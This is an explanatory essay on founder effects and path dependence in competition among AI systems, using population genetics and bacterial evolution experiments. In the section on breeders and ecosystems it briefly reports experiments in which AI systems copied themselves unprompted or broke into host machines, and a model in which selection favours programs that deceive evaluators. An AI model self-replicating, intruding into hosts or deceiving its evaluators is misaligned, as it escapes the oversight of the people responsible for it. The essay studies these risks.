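# Founder effects and path dependence in competition among AI systems

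## Can early choices outlast competition among AI systems?

AI systems already compete. Companies sell rival models to the same customers, programmers choose which model to build on, and each running copy uses computing power that another system could have used. So far, people make most of the decisions in this competition. If AI systems start to earn money, hold resources and design their own successors with less human direction, competition may grow much stronger, and the systems that leave the most copies will make up a growing share of the population. Biologists call this selection, which is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more copies than others.

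Developers and governments are already deciding which models others may copy, what values to train into them and which laws apply. These decisions create starting conditions, meaning the lineages, values and institutions in place when competition among AI systems becomes strong. A lineage is a system together with all systems derived from it by copying, design, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or training on its outputs. Other fields have long studied whether starting conditions can have lasting effects. Population geneticists study this as the founder effect, and economists and historians study it as path dependence.

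Fatalists answer that early choices will not matter. They argue that competition spreads whichever traits win resources and copies, and that the environment determines which traits those are. If the founders lack a useful trait, some descendant will acquire it by mutation, learning or design, and there is plenty of time for this to happen. The early population then has no lasting effect, just as a marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it lands. The economist Robin Hanson, whose forecasts rest mostly on competition and selection, points out in *Will Design Escape Selection?* that the parties, cities and nations that people hope will restrain competition also compete. A commenter under *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a LessWrong summary of work by the philosopher William MacAskill, said of those who try to make things permanent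 that "they will lose to those who keep the ability to change."

Competition among AI systems may have several stable outcomes, in which case early choices can decide which one it reaches. Suppose most AI agents already settle their contracts through one set of rules. An agent built for a better set finds nobody to trade with and does worse, so the common rules persist. A different set would have persisted just as firmly if it had come first.

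Some lineages may be unable to reach some useful traits. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI evolution as a branching tree of programs in which each program designs its successors and no path leads back. Fitness in the model is the computing power that humans give to a program's descendants. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise, and it can fall to zero if each program writes a worse successor. Harris then assumes that fitness has a ceiling and that every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions, fitness converges on the highest value reachable from the program at the root of the tree, so a population with a different root may have a different maximum.

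### A future almost no one would have chosen

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which Guive Assadi wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest account of what is at stake. It defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition among states, firms or other actors pushes the world onto a course that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Firms competing for customers under deliberately designed rules don't make a future evolutionary, because people chose that arrangement.

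Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, and most people would probably have declined the change, but nobody could decline it for everyone. This is good evidence for the fatalist where one way of life produces far more than another, but much weaker evidence about features that put a farming society at little disadvantage, such as its gods or its rules of inheritance. Assadi grants that some constitutions and many features of the world religions have lasted without obviously being the most competitive option.

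Competition could produce an evolutionary future in two ways. If technology eventually stagnates, whatever practices are advantageous at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change what the actors want, so that even if they later gain the power to choose, they will choose according to values it has already shaped. Assadi imagines digital minds that copy themselves easily and whose users adapt them to particular jobs. These minds might come to focus better, enjoy work more or fear underperforming, and gradually lose goals that no longer help them, much as whales lost their feet.

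Any of three conditions could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central power. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, rotated through them and enforced the rules themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore competitive pressure and live as they liked.

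Assadi derives a lower bound from these three conditions. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least the chance that all three are absent. Someone who gives each condition an even chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, must put the probability of an evolutionary future at one in eight or more. Getting it below one percent requires about 80 percent confidence in each condition. But the bound rests on the assumption that unrestrained competition leaves nothing of what people chose beforehand, which the reply to the fatalist contradicts.

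The modern world may lead us to underestimate how strong competition can be. Most people now live far above subsistence and can keep up practices that bring them no material benefit. Technology also changes too fast for any set of institutions to win out before the conditions that favor it disappear. Assadi thinks both of these circumstances could end, and that competition would then become strong again.

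### What selection requires

Three things have to be present for selection: variation, heredity and differential copying. The members of a population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more copies than others because of how they differ. (Even copying may be more than selection strictly needs. Simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* treat a population in which members merely survive or fail to survive as evolving too.)

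AI systems vary in their weights, instructions and tools, and customer demand gives some of them far more running copies and derivatives than others. How much they inherit also varies. A copied model is identical to its parent, and a fine-tuned one usually keeps much of what its parent had, but Harris warns that advanced AIs may design descendants that have little in common with them after a single generation. Traits can also cross between lineages, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Because selection works only on what offspring inherit, weak heredity undermines the fatalist view that competition will override early choices, but it equally undermines the hope that a well-chosen founder will have a lasting influence.

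In Lo and Zhao's model (*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, 2026), a population that relies on selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt if few of its members start with the best behaviour. This dependence on the starting mix disappears when individuals pass on what they have learned. Because AI systems can inherit learned improvements, a head start may protect a poor behaviour much less among them than among animals.

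*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that met all three requirements. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All were copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to each agent. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, while the other ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a fragment of text) an agent wrote. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, each with an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents were not told the payment rule.

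Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 percent to 94 percent where mistakes cost money and fell from 37 percent to 10 percent where words cost money. Each run had its own founders and accidents, yet no run in the second market finished above any run in the first, as a fatalist would predict. The result also gives the other side some support, because the two groups diverged due to the payment rule, an institution that somebody put in place at the start. The experimenters held that rule fixed throughout, whereas competitors in a real economy might be able to change it.

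### Breeders and ecosystems

In the experiment, the market did the selecting under rules that people had written. A 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) addressed who does the selecting in the real world. In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" conditions, in which humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" conditions, in which selection arises from the open environment. Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time without supervision, is a small example of an ecosystem. Parasites evolved in it, and then parasites of those parasites. The three researchers think that current methods are gradually moving away from breeder conditions.

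The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that AI is domesticated and nowhere near feral. In an essay for Human Progress, he explains that biologists judge domestication by who controls reproduction, and that house cats are only partly domesticated by that standard. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of his letter to PNAS, applies the standard to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. Müller and his co-authors see this system as a step towards the ecosystem, but Boudry observes that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

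Much of the argument concerns models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and his co-authors think that when many hobbyists, companies and criminals copy and modify such models, the result looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry considers this breeding by many people, which is how medieval farmers produced their crops and dogs. He is right that this differs from selection in the wild, but breeders who compete with one another are less free than a single breeder. A breeder who keeps a trait that makes a model less competitive loses customers to one who drops it, so the customers eventually, in effect, do the selecting.

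The two sides also disagree about whether selective breeding can keep AI under human control. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which had no bearing on the farmer's control, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive capacity. Boudry answers that chess programs have far outgrown human players without becoming any harder to control. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into host machines to do so. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that dog breeders judged by outward behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but they did not rely on test results produced by the dogs. In Harris's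 model, if deceiving human evaluators gets a program more copies than its real ability alone would, selection favours deception along with ability, even while humans still allocate all the computing power.

They are closer on what to do than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he accepts that feral AI would be hard to stamp out because each attempt would favour the variants best at escaping it. Nobody yet has a way to tell how far along a given system is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure whether a model and the software around it can evolve. They consider the breeder–ecosystem distinction hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

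Whether AI systems are selected by breeders or by an open environment affects how long early choices last, because it affects how much copying rates differ. If an honest sales agent leaves one percent fewer copies per round than a dishonest one, a breeder who cares about honesty can make up the difference by copying the honest agent anyway. In an open environment nobody does this, and after 500 rounds the dishonest lineage outnumbers an honest one that started at the same size by about 150 to one. If the honest agent leaves ten percent fewer copies, reaching that ratio takes only 48 rounds. Breeders can also select harshly, as when a company retires every model but one, but they choose which trait to select for and can stop.

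A reader of Boudry's essay raised a point that neither side had pursued. No AI is wild, though some might go feral, and feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them. They still wag their slightly curled tails and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. AI bred for docility might likewise stay fairly docile after escaping. The analogy is loose, and it doesn't show how many generations docility would last if it were a competitive disadvantage.

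### Persistence and difference

A founder effect is the lasting influence on a population of the few individuals that started it, whether or not their traits were advantageous. Pilgrim and colleagues showed this clearly in a third set of runs, which had no money and no bankruptcy. Each round, they replaced two of the twenty agents, picked at random, with altered copies of others, also picked at random. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages remained, and the largest held 32 percent of the population. Any quirk in the prompt of that lineage's founder had a good chance of spreading with the lineage by luck alone.

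Path dependence is a broader concept, covering any situation in which the outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives the example of the US Constitution, whose framers wrote into it liberal values that are still recognisable, and more powerful, some 250 years later.

Lock-in is an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes. For example, suppose whoever first reaches a star system may keep it, and defending a system is far easier than attacking it. Almost any division of the stars is possible before the settlers leave, but the division that exists once they arrive will probably last, even if life within each system keeps changing. MacAskill also discusses AI systems built to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Hanson objects, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that even a power that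 ruled Earth for ages would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so nothing is locked in forever. For decisions about AI now, it is enough to consider whether early choices would survive a few decades of strong competition.

People can shape three things before that competition begins: which lineages others copy first, what values those systems start with, and which laws and customs they inherit. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* has a similar list of what lock-in might make permanent, but it includes distributions of power instead of lineages. For an attempt to shape any of the three to succeed, the feature has to persist once competition is strong, and the attempt has to change the outcome. MacAskill sets both conditions for an effect on the far future, and adds that one must be able to predict whether the effect is for the better.

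An early choice can easily pass one test and fail the other. An instruction to double-check every calculation would have flourished if someone had seeded the first arithmetic market with it, but prompts with that instruction evolved there anyway, so its success would not have depended on the seeding. In the second market, an instruction to explain each step would have made a difference in the opening rounds, but the prompts with it would then have gone bankrupt.

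## How long an early advantage lasts under selection

Suppose one AI lineage makes up 99 percent of a population and a rival makes up the other 1 percent. The rival leaves more copies, so that in each generation (one round of copying and replacement) its numbers grow by a factor of 1 + s relative to the incumbent's. The ratio of the two shares changes by the same factor, and after t generations:

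ratio of rival to incumbent = starting ratio × (1 + s)^t

Biologists fit this formula to real competitions. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* uses it to measure how fast one strain of a bacterium displaces another inside fruit-fly cells. In the AI example, the rival catches up when (1 + s)^t reaches 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1 + s).

| Rival's advantage per generation | Generations to draw level from 1% | Generations to draw level from 0.01% |
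|---|---|---|
| 1% (s = 0.01) | 462 | 926 |
| 5% (s = 0.05) | 94 | 189 |
| 50% (s = 0.5) | 11 | 23 |

A lead about a hundred times larger only doubles the time the rival needs to catch up, because the rival's growth compounds. Halving the rival's advantage has roughly the same effect and is probably much easier to do. With a 1 percent advantage, the rival still has less than 3 percent of the population after 100 generations, so the incumbent may look safe for a long time.

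How long this takes in years depends on the length of a generation. If customers reconsider their choice of AI system once a month, 462 generations last more than 38 years. If copies start and stop daily, the same number lasts 15 months. Reports that divide one growth rate by another can also mislead. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) criticises biologists for this practice, because the difference between the rates drives the change in shares. A rival that grows 2 percent a month against the incumbent's 1 percent is growing "twice as fast", but the ratio of their market shares shifts by only about 1 percent a month.

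### Chance and small numbers

The formula ignores luck. A rival with only a few copies can die out by accident, however good it is. Biologists call random changes in the shares of a population drift, and they often study it with the Moran process, a model with a fixed population of N members. Each step of the process picks one member at random, with better odds for fitter ones, and copies it. The copy replaces another member picked at random. This continues until fixation, when every member carries the same variant.

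Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the chance that a variant gets there. If its members have fitness r relative to everyone else, the next change in their number is r times as likely to be a gain as a loss. Each extra copy then adds 1/r times as much to the chance of takeover as the copy before it did. These additions form a geometric series that must sum to 1 when the variant has all N places, so i copies take over with probability:

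(1 − r^−i) / (1 − r^−N)

A neutral trait does not affect how many copies its bearer leaves, so r is 1. Each copy then adds the same amount to the probability, which is i/N.

Ten copies in a population of 1,000 have a 1 percent chance of taking over if they are neutral, and less than one chance in 10^22 if they have a 5 percent disadvantage. With a 5 percent advantage (r = 1.05), the chance is about 39 percent, so the incumbents still win about 61 percent of the time. But they have to win every time such a rival appears, and the chance that at least one of five separate attempts of ten copies each succeeds is about 91 percent.

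A neutral trait's chance of spreading to the whole population therefore equals its share among the founders. A trait that begins in 99 percent of the population has a 99 percent chance of ending up in all of it, and in a large population its share will barely change for a very long time. When two neutral lineages have 500 members each, one takes about 700 generations, on average, to replace the other. With 500,000 members each, it takes about 700,000. If a trait lowers fitness, a large initial share only delays its loss as long as better rivals keep arising, but they may not. In Harris's model of self-designing AIs, some improvements are out of a lineage's reach, and experiments with *E. coli* bacteria have tested how regularly separate populations find the same improvements.

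Counting copies can make the AI population look less subject to luck than it is. *The Effect of Post-Reproductive Lifespan on the Fixation Probability of Beneficial Mutations* starts from the geneticist Motoo Kimura's approximation, in which a single beneficial mutant's chance of spreading to the whole population is proportional to its advantage and to the effective population size divided by the headcount. The effective size is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. If a company replaces a million running copies of a model at once, they count as closer to one individual than to a million.

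Selection among a handful of independent competitors is unreliable. In a Moran population of ten, split five against five, the side with a 5 percent fitness advantage wins only 56 percent of the time. In an evenly split population of 1,000, it almost always wins.

Uneven success also makes it less likely that a better variant takes over. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* examines a rule of thumb from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, that a single mutant with a small advantage s takes over with a probability of about 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. With a 5 percent advantage and a variance of 1, the probability is about 10 percent. If a few releases win most of the users, the variance is much larger. At a variance of 20, the probability falls to about 0.5 percent.

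Chance also matters most when the population is young. In the limit of very weak selection, *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) finds that a single mutant in a growing population takes over with probability one divided by the population's initial size. A neutral quirk in one of ten founding systems thus has a one in ten chance of becoming universal, even if the population later grows to a billion. That chance falls to one in a thousand if the quirk first appears in one of a thousand systems.

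### A variant that spread by luck

Two coronavirus variants show a probable founder effect and its later loss to selection. *Emergence and spread of a SARS-CoV-2 variant through Europe in the summer* (Hodcroft, Zuber and colleagues, 2021) traced the variant B.1.177, or 20E (EU1), to Spain in June 2020. It seems to have spread first among farm workers in Aragon and Catalonia. Within a month of its first detection it accounted for about half of Spanish samples. After borders reopened, holidaymakers carried it home hundreds of times. By autumn it made up 15 to 80 percent of samples in many other European countries.

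A small advantage is hard to tell from a lucky start, even with an enormous number of genetic samples. Hodcroft and colleagues found no evidence that B.1.177 was more transmissible. A model in which the variant spread no faster than its competitors reproduced the shape of its rise but underestimated its final share by a factor of up to 11, depending on the country. They attribute most of the gap to undercounted infections among travellers, and German authorities did record about 2.2 times as many infections from Spain as the model predicted. Hinch, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues (2022) disagree. In *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 variant fitness and the impact of interventions in England*, they estimate that B.1.177 was 14 percent more transmissible than earlier variants.

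The next variant, Alpha, spread much faster than B.1.177. Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, estimated the difference in growth rates at 0.104 per day, or 77 percent per generation of 5.5 days. At that rate, a variant goes from 1 percent of infections to parity with its rival in about 44 days. Alpha caused roughly 95 percent of new infections in England by the end of March 2021, and B.1.177's head start had delayed its replacement by a few months.

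Davies and colleagues also considered whether Alpha's growth was a founder effect, with the variant starting in places where people met more often. They found no substantial difference in social contacts between areas where Alpha was common and where it was rare, and its growth advantage was consistent across UK regions. The same check would work for AI. A model that owes its success to one distribution deal should gain only where the deal applies, while a model with a real advantage should gain in markets that otherwise have little in common.

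### Traits that spread together

A trait can spread without helping its bearer if the bearer succeeds for some other reason. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Suppose a founding AI lineage is 10 percent better than its competitors at winning customers, but also has a habit that reduces its number of copies by 2 percent. Its combined fitness is 1.10 × 0.98, or about 1.08, so the lineage spreads and the habit spreads with it. A neutral habit would spread too. If descendants can only inherit all of the founder's traits together, its values may become universal because it was good at programming.

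Yeast can reproduce with or without sex, which makes it convenient for testing the effect of recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents during sexual reproduction. Recombination can separate a useful gene from the genes around it. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes yeast populations without recombination in which clearly harmful mutations spread to the whole population because they shared a genome with strongly beneficial ones. In populations with recombination, selection kept the beneficial mutations and removed the harmful ones.

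Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, followed a gene variant that raises the mutation rate. In diploid yeast (cells with two sets of chromosomes), the variant rose in every asexual population, sometimes almost to fixation within 150 generations, and declined in every sexual one. It also declined in asexual yeast with a single set of chromosomes, so asexual reproduction alone did not guarantee its rise. Raynes and colleagues report that the variant's direct harm to fitness was enough by itself to explain this decline.

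Most hitchhiking mutations seem to do little harm. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* discusses a study of 116 mutations that had hitchhiked in asexual yeast. About 80 percent were neutral, about 3 percent were significantly harmful, and only one reduced fitness by more than 1 percent. Some of the apparently neutral mutations may have been harmful by amounts too small to detect, and these effects could add up. For someone hoping to attach a value to a successful AI lineage, the result suggests that the value should reduce the lineage's fitness as little as possible.

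AI developers have several ways to separate a useful trait from the traits inherited with it, as sexual reproduction can in organisms. They can merge models by combining the weights of two systems that descend from a common base. They can distil a model by training another on its outputs. They can also copy a single feature, such as a search tool or a training method, without the rest of the system. In the example above, a competitor that copies the founder's programming skills without the disadvantageous habit grows about 2 percent faster per generation than the founder. Starting from 1 percent of the population, it becomes as common as the founder after 227 generations.

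Copying a single feature is the cleanest way to separate it from a model's other traits. Distillation separates two traits only if the outputs pass on one without the other, and merging may transfer many unintended traits. A developer who keeps a model's weights and methods secret therefore keeps its traits together for longer, whether its values are good or bad.

### Small foundings and full habitats

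Human populations with few founders show the genetic effects for many generations. *Reconstructing the history of founder events using genome-wide patterns of allele sharing* estimates founder intensity in 16 island populations and 97 continental ones. This measure is higher when a population descends from fewer people or stays small for longer. The island average was about 2.5 times the continental one. Founder intensity in Iceland, Malta, Orkney and Sardinia was at least as high as in Ashkenazi Jews, and in some island groups in Papua New Guinea, the Philippines and Taiwan it was almost five to ten times the Ashkenazi figure.

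In most of these cases, the estimated founder event came after people first settled the island, so the population probably continued to go through periods when it was small. Each of these periods can act as a new founding. If a price war or a chip shortage left only three AI developers in business, the traits of those three could matter more than anything about the dozens before them.

Traits that all the founders share last better than traits that differ among them. Thale cress, a small weed, colonised two of the Cape Verde islands with an estimated 40 founding plants on one and 48 on the other. *Parallel reduction in flowering time from de novo mutations enable evolutionary rescue* calculates that fewer than 2 in 10,000 of the variants that differ among today's plants came from the founders, and that new mutations supplied almost all the rest. That count leaves out genes that every founder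 carried in the same form, most of which are presumably still there. Similarly, a trait that all of the first competitive AI systems share is more likely to last than one that a single developer adds.

Early arrivals can also keep later ones out. In *Founder takes all*, Waters, Fraser and Hewitt (2013) propose that this one principle explains many patterns in the distribution of genes and species, from the recolonisation of land after the ice ages to the human expansion out of Africa. The first colonists multiply in empty space, and their descendants are so numerous by the time others arrive that the newcomers leave little trace. When an extinction empties the space, a surviving lineage quickly expands into it.

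*Fine-scale genetic breaks driven by historical range dynamics and ongoing density-barrier effects* finds this pattern in an estuary seaweed. The seaweed can reach new estuaries, since it has colonised them, yet even nearby populations exchange very few genes.

The i/N rule explains part of this. Ten neutral immigrants who join ten residents have an even chance of founding the eventual population, while ten who join 990 residents have a 1 percent chance. *The founder space race* (2013), a reply to Waters and colleagues, objects that "density-dependent" misdescribes how residents impede newcomers and leaves out some of the main mechanisms. The objection matters for AI because a better rival can overcome being outnumbered, as Alpha did, but can't grow if the incumbents hold every chip and never give one up.

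Selection can also stop when a habitat fills up. Chevin describes two types that grow at different speeds but can reach the same maximum population. The faster type gains share while there is room, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as the habitat fills, and the shares then stay roughly constant. Faster-growing AI lineages might likewise gain most while companies are still building data centres. Once computing power stops expanding, a lineage would have to take resources from others to gain share.

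In *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026) study "replacers", whose new copies always displace a member of another type if there is one. In the ordinary Moran process, a new copy often replaces a member of its own type, which leaves the mix of types unchanged. Some fruit-fly cells behave like replacers, killing neighbours that lack a competitive trait they have, and so do people who argue only with those who disagree with them. A single neutral replacer takes over a population of 1,000 with a probability of about 2.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for an ordinary neutral mutant.

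Once replacers fill the population, they are extremely hard to remove. In large populations with rare mutations, they predominate in the long run even if they reproduce at only 37 percent of the ordinary rate. This is a serious exception to the idea that a head start only delays the loss of a trait that slows reproduction. It is also an unwelcome exception, because the protected trait is a form of aggression. An AI sales agent that put all its effort into winning over rivals' customers would have some of the same advantage.

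### When the advantage changes

The arithmetic so far mostly assumes that the rival's advantage stays constant, but in practice the incumbent's developers will respond. Suppose a rival starts at 1 percent of the population and gains 5 percent on the incumbent each generation, but after 50 generations the incumbent's developers copy whatever gave the rival its edge. The rival's share then levels off at about 10 percent, and the incumbent's other traits survive because its lineage could adopt the rival's advantage.

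Conditions may also fluctuate, which can favour the majority. A rival that gains 5 percent in one generation and loses 5 percent in the next ends each pair of generations slightly behind, since 1.05 × 0.95 is less than 1. But *Genotype by random environmental interactions gives an advantage to non-favored minor alleles* reports that random environments can help a rare variant that selection does not favour on average.

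An advantage may depend on which other agents are present. For example, agents with better contract rules may find nobody to trade with if the others still use older rules. Suppose each agent earns 3 from a deal between two agents of the newer type, 2 from a deal between two of the older type, and nothing from a mixed deal. If the newer type's share is x and agents meet at random, its members earn 3x on average and the others earn 2(1 − x). These are equal at x = 0.4. If the newer type's share is below that, it shrinks and the older type keeps its lead, but if its share is higher, the newer type takes over.

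A newcomer can still cross the threshold by chance. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) discusses the "one-third rule", under which a single newcomer in a large population with weak selection is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if the threshold is below one third. In this example, the threshold is that low only if a pair of newcomers earns more than twice as much as a pair of incumbents. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* finds that the rule can fail in a growing population, where selection can help a newcomer even if the threshold is one third or higher.

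Other payoffs favour whichever type is rare. Suppose two honest agents earn 2 each from a deal. A dishonest agent that meets an honest one earns 3 and leaves the honest one with 1, while two dishonest agents earn nothing. Dishonest agents then earn more than honest ones only when most agents are honest. The population moves towards an even split whether it starts with 99 percent honest agents or 1 percent, so the founders' proportions disappear even though both traits persist. Chance could eventually eliminate one of them, but Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time until this happens grows exponentially with population size.

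## Whether repeated evolution reaches the same result

As long as better rivals keep appearing, a head start only delays an incumbent's loss. Whether they do depends on whether different lineages reach the same improvements or their ancestry limits what they can find.

Biologists have argued about whether evolution would repeat itself since the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould published *Wonderful Life* in 1989. Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and replaying it, and doubted that anything like humans would appear again. Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, replied that natural selection leaves organisms few good options: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His examples in *Evolution* (Conway Morris, 2010) include the rotary motor that bacteria use to swim. Archaea, a separate group of single-celled organisms, evolved one independently.

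Both sides of the argument over whether evolution repeats itself can list many examples. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, count at least five separate origins of sabre teeth among mammals, but only one origin each for elephants, chameleons and the platypus. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but the bird uses its beak and long tongue, while the lemur uses its teeth and a long finger. Such lists can't settle the argument, because nobody knows how many lineages faced the conditions that favoured sabre teeth and never evolved them.

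The philosopher John Beatty noticed that Gould described his thought experiment of replaying the tape of life in two ways. In one version, the tape restarts from identical conditions, so any difference in the outcome is due to chance. In the other, someone changes a small detail at the start. The second version matters to anyone hoping to shape the start of competition among AI systems. Biologists can run both versions with bacteria.

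### Separating adaptation, chance and history

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the routine. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh broth containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over between six and seven generations before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

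After 2,000 generations the twelve populations had similar fitness on glucose, but they differed far more in their fitness on other sugars, which had changed as a side effect. According to Blount, fitness varied a hundred times as much between populations on maltose and lactose as it did on glucose. Michael Travisano, Judith Mongold, Albert Bennett and Lenski used these differences in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995). They took one clone from each population, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew all 36 on maltose for 1,000 generations.

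This design separates the effects of adaptation, chance and history on the result. The average change across all 36 populations measures adaptation. The three populations that share a founder start out identical, so differences among them measure chance. Differences between populations with different founders, beyond those due to chance, measure history.

Selection erased most, but not all, of the founders' effect on fitness. Populations whose founders had grown poorly on maltose caught up with the others. Travisano (1993) calculated that adaptation was almost five times as important as ancestry to final fitness, and that ancestry was three times as important as chance.

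Cell size was only weakly correlated with fitness, and history and chance influenced it much more than they influenced fitness. A second experiment, which changed the temperature instead of the sugar, showed the same difference.

Strong selection erases the founders' influence on the traits it acts on, but it can leave their influence on other traits intact. Suppose two founding AI models differ in programming skill and in how readily they disagree with users. Competition for programming customers would soon narrow the gap in skill, but the models might still differ in how readily they disagree if customers hardly cared about it.

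A thousand generations may be too few to show whether a trait is protected or slowly disappearing. If a variant reproduces 0.1 percent less than its rival each generation, the ratio of the variant to the rival is still about 37 percent of its starting value after a thousand generations. Selection of that strength could have been acting on cell size, and the experiment would have been too short to show what size the cells would eventually reach.

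The maltose results also show that similar performance in one environment can hide large differences in another. The twelve populations performed similarly on glucose because selection had acted on growth in glucose. Two AI models with the same scores on the tasks customers pay for may likewise differ a great deal on tasks nobody has yet rewarded.

### Landscapes with several peaks

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb across a fitness landscape, an image the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each point is a possible genotype, and its height is that genotype's fitness. Mutation moves a population to nearby points, and selection favours the uphill moves. If the landscape is smooth and has one peak, every population eventually reaches it, but on a rugged landscape with several peaks, a population can get stuck on a low one.

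Ruggedness arises when the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose changes A and B each reduce fitness by 5 percent on their own but raise it by 10 percent together. Selection works against either change in a lineage that has neither, so that lineage tends to stay where it is. A lineage that happened to start with A needs only B to raise its fitness from 0.95 to 1.10. The two lineages live in the same environment and could in principle reach the same peak, but only the second has an uphill path to it. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that if mutations affected fitness independently of one another, history would have no meaningful effect.

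AI developers can make two changes at once, which bacteria can do only by a rare coincidence. A company may therefore be able to adopt a pair of changes that are harmful separately but beneficial together, even where bacteria would get stuck, provided that someone at the company suspects the combination would be better.

Lineages can also differ in how well they improve. In one of Lenski's populations, a lineage drove a fitter one extinct despite being clearly less fit early on. Blount and colleagues describe how researchers revived four early clones and let them evolve again. The eventual winners prevailed because an interaction between two genes made them more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. Similarly, the AI model that leads when competition becomes strong may lose to one that is easier to improve.

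### Citrate use in one population of twelve

Besides glucose, the broth in Lenski's flasks has always contained a second possible food, citrate, in about twelve times the amount. *E. coli* can't take up citrate when oxygen is present, and for more than 30,000 generations none of the populations used it. By generation 31,500, weak citrate users had appeared in one population. Stronger ones followed, and shortly after generation 33,000 the population grew several times larger. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that thirty years into the experiment, the other eleven populations still had no citrate users.

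Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) considered two explanations for why one population evolved the ability to use citrate. The trait might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made the trait easier to reach. Rerunning evolution from the frozen samples can distinguish the two, because only under the second explanation should later ancestors produce citrate users more often than earlier ones.

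The team ran three sets of reruns. The first repeated the original daily routine, and 4 of 72 populations evolved citrate use. The other two looked for mutants on plates of citrate medium, and 5 of 340 cultures and 8 of 2,800 produced them. All 17 successes came from ancestors from generation 20,000 or later. Blount also reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. If the ancestor could produce the trait under those conditions, it probably did so less than once in 2.8 trillion cells.

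Some change before generation 20,000 had therefore improved the odds, but even the later ancestors failed in the great majority of reruns. A favourable founder may likewise make a good outcome many times more likely while leaving it improbable.

Later work explains part of the long delay. In the original ancestor, citrate use was slightly beneficial, but mutations that improved growth on glucose helped far more, and bacteria carrying them outcompeted any weak citrate user. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* attributes the reversal to bacteria adapting to eat acetate, a by-product of growth on glucose, which altered their metabolism and made citrate use slightly beneficial again. By then, mutations with large benefits had become rare, so a weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve and gain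 a much larger advantage than the glucose mutations had given.

### An objection to the citrate result

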